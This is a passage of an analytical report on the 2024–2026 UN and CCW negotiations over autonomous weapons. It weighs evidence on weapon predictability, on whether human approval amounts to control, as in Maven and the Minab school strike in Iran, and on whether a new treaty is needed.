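At the UN General Assembly, by contrast, a majority is enough to adopt a resolution. On 2 December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. The resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to countries outside the CCW. The consultations had no power to adopt a treaty, and a General Assembly resolution can't oblige a state to join one.

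On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a more demanding text, which called on CCW members to move to negotiations. 日本時事新聞 reported a result of 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States and Israel joined the three opponents of 2024, and China abstained. Comparing the two votes is an imperfect way to measure how opinion had changed, because the texts differed in what they called for.

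### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The last session of the mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the UN's *6th Meeting* (2026), an automatic transcript, Mexico's delegate argued on 2 September for a rule requiring armies to test these weapons in conditions that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Nolan had doubted that such testing was possible outside a combat zone, but the delegate did not refer to her. Mexico also welcomed wording on predictability, explainability and traceability.

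The GGE adopted its report by consensus on the final day. The report described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by its operator. It excluded cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides the specific target and the timing. A guided missile is therefore outside the definition, as Nolan wanted. But read literally, the exclusion might also cover a commander who approves a computer's choice of target within seconds, the practice that worried her in Project Convergence.

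According to 日本時事新聞, states also agreed that armies should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- place suitable limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation;
- make it possible to stop or disable a weapon where feasible;
- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias.

The United States and Russia had now accepted a report that mentioned a danger Nolan had described in 2019. The report presented these points as ways to comply with existing law. Proposals for new prohibitions had less success. The ICRC had wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, and it complained that the GGE had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support, but the final text left it out.

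In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames those two countries. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The Review Conference that received this report opened in Geneva on 16 November, and procedural disputes began on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers, and Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that more than three times as many states supported a treaty as the 30 that had backed a ban in 2019, though supporting a binding instrument is a looser criterion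 than backing a ban.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the GGE to draft a protocol within a year. Ireland, where Nolan had led the Campaign's work, had spent part of 2019 looking for compromise wording. No document connects her with Ireland's position in 2026. The comparison below covers the main proposals and the states' final decision.

| | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
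|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

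Løvold describes how the proposal for a protocol by 2028 became the decision in the last row. By Thursday evening the proposal's main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed on. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then a protocol again. After further concessions it became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about 2:00 on Saturday morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

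Much of the negotiation happened behind closed doors, and the official final document doesn't name the states that objected. But an AFP report in Geo News says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that Russian opposition weakened the outcome. The talks ended after 4:00.

The final document, due to appear as CCW/CONF.VII/11, gives the GGE until 2028 to write an instrument by consensus. The instrument is to specify which rules of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. Portugal suggested something close to this in 2019. The GGE must also consider whether the law needs further development, and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Its next session begins on 1 March 2027.

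The ICRC called the decision a missed opportunity. A diplomat who took part told AFP that a protocol "remains a possibility", with a short deadline. The decision goes a step beyond the 2023 mandate because the GGE will now write an instrument, not just elements of one. But a binding protocol would need consensus in the GGE and then among the CCW states, and the governments that removed "negotiate" in November 2026 can block it at either stage.

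A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia and the United States could let other states adopt one without joining it themselves. By refusing to do so, they prevent willing governments from making binding rules within the convention. Those governments could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions, and Løvold argues that they now must. Japan argued for staying within the CCW in its 2024 submission to the UN, saying that rules will only be effective if the countries with the most advanced technology take part.

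## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Supporters of a treaty and the governments that opposed it disagreed about whether testing and limits on use can make autonomous weapons predictable enough, whether human approval amounts to control, and whether these worries call for a new treaty. The opposing governments did not defend unreliable weapons. Far more evidence exists now than in 2019, but most of it concerns software that recommends targets to people. As of August 2026, the United Nations and the ICRC had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons in battle, according to Associated Press' *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

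### Can testing and limits make the weapons predictable?

Nolan thought the problem might be unsolvable. Opponents of a ban think an army can test a weapon, learn where it works and use it only there. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which the GGE received as working paper CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7 during its August session, partly supports both views. It draws on a June 2018 meeting with independent experts and on further research, so it reports informed opinion rather than experimental results.

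The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A weapon might succeed in 99 trials out of 100 while nobody can tell what will cause the failure. People can also understand how a system works without knowing what it will do. An anti-vehicle mine, for example, works in a very simple way, but the person who lays it doesn't know who will drive over it. All autonomous systems have this uncertainty about what they will do because their surroundings trigger them. With machine learning, users often can't see how the software reaches its output either.

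Restricting a weapon's task, area and running time mainly reduces uncertainty about the outcome, because the weapon will meet fewer things that could cause it to make errors. The ICRC accepted this but doubted that armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". It also noted that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars require human supervision and operating limits in addition to testing.

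Testing can establish reliability, but it takes a lot of trials. To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 operations, testers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Simulation makes thousands of trials affordable, and the draft before the GGE in March 2026 referred to "realistic simulations". The coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates in *Box IV* (2026) that these could only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, which always respond to the same input in the same way. That seems too strong, since a simulation can reveal faults in complicated software too. But it can't show how a weapon will respond to something its designers never thought to simulate.

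The best-known figures on military image recognition come from Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its stated confidence was 90%. The general who described the program said it had been trained on the wrong data. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven, the project over which Nolan left Google, was roughly 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

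These numbers support Nolan's warning about surroundings unlike those in the training data. But they are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they measure danger to civilians poorly. A single accuracy figure counts overlooking a tank and mistaking a bus for a tank as equal errors, though only the second is likely to get the passengers killed.

Evidence from Ukraine supports the same conclusion but is thinner. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He was speaking from experience as a manufacturer and gave no sample size or rate of wrongful attacks. Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company Livingstone spoke to left the final decision to an operator. But Matviyuk is working towards more autonomy, and thinks automatic targeting is effective in large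 offensives against targets that are not hidden. His position is close to the ICRC's view that a great deal depends on the environment, although he would allow much more than the ICRC would.

Later evidence supports Nolan's claims about deception and unfamiliar surroundings. Her claim that developers could only properly test these weapons in combat zones is right about camouflaged targets on a front line, but less convincing for a weapon restricted to an empty area of sea.

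Nolan's weakest claim in hindsight is that AI could not give reasons a human would understand. Livingstone writes that by 2026 Maven was using Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft legal justifications for strikes. Any officer can read such a justification and may spot a false assumption in it. But the text doesn't necessarily describe how the software reached its recommendation, and if the underlying data is wrong, a well-written justification could make the mistake more persuasive. Operators therefore still can't rely on these explanations to catch errors.

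An army could narrow this dispute by giving a weapon to independent testers, who would try it in conditions its developers had not seen and publish how often it attacked the wrong thing. A low error rate throughout the weapon's permitted area and conditions would be a good case for regulation instead of a ban, but Nolan's position would be much stronger if small changes in weather or disguise made the rate jump. None of the figures above comes from such a test.

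### Does human approval amount to control?

Pentagon officials emphasise that Maven does not select targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. ICRAC's answer is that this depends on what those commanders know and can do. On 26 March 2019, Peter Asaro read the GGE a statement in which ICRAC (2019) proposed three conditions for controlling a weapon:

- A commander or operator is fully aware of the situation in the target area for each attack, and can react to anything that has changed since planning.
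- That person thinks actively about each attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and whom else the attack might harm.
- Someone can quickly suspend or abort the attack.

Asaro offered these as a starting point for negotiations. Read literally, they are too strict, because no commander has full awareness of a battlefield and nobody can call back an ordinary artillery shell. They are more useful as a checklist for when an army says a human is in control.

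Others have since warned that approval can satisfy an army's rules without meeting such conditions. In March 2024 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training and research foundation, told the GGE that more autonomy might produce "nominal" control. GCSP (2024) argued that a person needs enough context, and the mental and physical capacity, to question the machine's suggestions. It also said there was clear evidence that AI-enabled targeting does not reduce civilian casualties, but gave no figures.

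In April 2025, ICRAC (2025) told the UN Secretary-General that faster, larger-scale targeting makes human judgement impossible or meaningless. It called the case for speed circular, with each side automating because the other might. It also questioned the data, because armies may label people "affiliates" of an armed group without clearly defining the term. An operator with plenty of time could still approve a bad target if the category was vague.

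The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested these concerns on a large scale. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, ranks targets and suggests how to attack them. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that human officers supposedly reviewed every target, but he quotes a researcher who feared that approval could become "a mere formality".

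The first day's total works out at one target every 86 seconds, but teams working in parallel would each have had longer to decide. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, for instance, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Analysts had also prepared many targets long before the war. The pace was extraordinary, but the totals can't establish whether reviewers had enough time, which depends on how many there were and what they had to check.

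#### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials whom Livingstone cites. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US military databases still listed it as a military site.

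Former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people for the school strike in Iran. They said the compound was probably on a target list compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed changes in satellite images or failed to enter public information about the school in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can take in much more information than people can.

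Reports in September complicated this account. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), summarising US media, reported that Pentagon investigators had included over-reliance on AI among the causes. An analyst had noticed the site's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

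If these reports are accurate, the staff assumed the machine was making a check that it wasn't making. This differs from the mistake Nolan described with her "I-believe button", which is accepting a machine's answer against one's better judgement. The staff did not meet ICRAC's condition of awareness. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for recent evidence, and a means of aborting the attack would not have helped because the staff hadn't noticed anything wrong.

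The Pentagon's staffing decisions may also have mattered. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched a strategy for reducing civilian harm in 2022 and ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the software from the effect of having fewer staff assigned to protect civilians.

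#### Have the tools reduced civilian harm?

The longest record comes from Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm rose afterwards and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This before-and-after comparison can't show that Maven caused the rise, because other things changed too. President Trump had relaxed the rules protecting civilians in parts of Somalia in March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020). US strikes also rose from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Nobody outside the military can correct for this properly because the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified.

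Shabibi also describes a strike during the October 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven's correct detection of the vehicle contributed to a fatal mistake about who was in it.

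Such tools could plausibly protect civilians. The ICRC accepts that well-designed decision-support systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm, provided that they support human decisions rather than replace them. After Minab, the US military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so that it could flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The military also added more public information to its checks. These changes address the mistake that apparently led to the strike, but they are not yet evidence of fewer deaths. Maven still can't correct the military's main databases by itself.

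Much depends on how an army uses the time it saves. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

The evidence doesn't show how often people reject the machine's recommendations. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* says there is little transparency about this. The rejection rate would be informative but not conclusive, because its meaning depends on how many recommendations are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong and officers correctly reject ten, 40 bad targets still get through. If only ten are wrong, the same ten rejections catch every error.

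A better test would be to plant false targets among the real ones in a training exercise and count how many the reviewing officers catch, at different speeds and with different amounts of information. Airport security services test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into their X-ray scans. If the officers caught nearly all the false targets at wartime speed, the Pentagon could reasonably describe their approval as control, but if they caught few, human approval of every strike would provide little protection.

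### Does the engineering worry require a new treaty?

International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, as the United States argued in Geneva. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to review new weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Opponents of a treaty can therefore argue that weapons as unreliable as the ones Nolan described should fail these reviews, and that weapons that pass don't need to be banned.

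This works well for extreme cases, such as a weapon that picks targets at random. But the law sets no error rate above which a weapon becomes indiscriminate. A system might usually be right in clear weather and usually wrong in fog. Lawyers for three governments could apply the same law to it in good faith and reach different conclusions. One government's lawyers might approve the system for clear days, another's might reject it because weather changes, and a third's might approve it in all weather as long as a person confirmed each target.

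Critics also reply that each government conducts its own reviews, that practice is uneven, and that governments rarely publish the reviews. A government has often paid to develop the weapons it reviews, and no international body checks its conclusions. Secrecy makes it hard to measure how uneven the practice is. Governments have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since an enemy would learn from a full review when the weapon was likely to fail. But they could publish their methods and standards without publishing the results for each weapon.

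A single review is also less useful when a weapon relies on software, because an army may approve the weapon and then change how it behaves with an update the following week. Project Convergence's programmers were rewriting code every night, and Maven went through dozens of changes in less than seven months. Maven is also not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so governments may disagree about whether Article 36 covers it, even though its recommendations influence which targets people attack.

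Both sides can cite the Minab strike. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is already a legal duty. An opponent of a treaty could conclude that armies need to obey the existing rules rather than write new ones. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered the strike anyway, because the description the GGE agreed in September 2026 leaves out attacks in which a person decides the specific target and timing.

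But Minab also shows how much existing law depends on the attacker's willingness to investigate itself. As of 22 September, almost seven months after the strike, the United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility or published its investigation. New rules would improve on this only if they included some outside scrutiny, such as a duty to report on reviews and failures, and the states with the most advanced weapons accepted them.

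The strongest engineering reason for new rules is that they could settle in advance some questions that national reviewers now answer separately. For example, states could agree on how long and in what surroundings a weapon may operate without a human check. The ICRC asked states in 2019 to agree on the type and degree of human control, and later called on them, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, to negotiate new international rules. The non-binding text that the United States prefers could contain the same limits, but a government could abandon it whenever it became inconvenient.

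Some campaigners want a ban for reasons that no engineering result would change. In a May 2025 statement on ethics (ICRAC, *Statements*, 2025), Asaro said that accuracy and precision are not enough to justify killing. He would let carefully regulated weapons target military vehicles and installations autonomously, but not people, because he considers any killing decided by an algorithm arbitrary. Nolan had raised a similar objection in 2020. This objection is a better basis for a permanent ban on weapons that target people than unreliable software is.

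Governments could check how clear existing law is by giving the same weapon's test results to reviewers from several countries and asking each team where, if anywhere, an army could lawfully use it. If the teams largely agreed, the law would be clearer than its critics believe, though governments would still have to carry out their reviews. If the teams disagreed widely, governments would need a common standard, and the remaining argument would be whether to make it binding.
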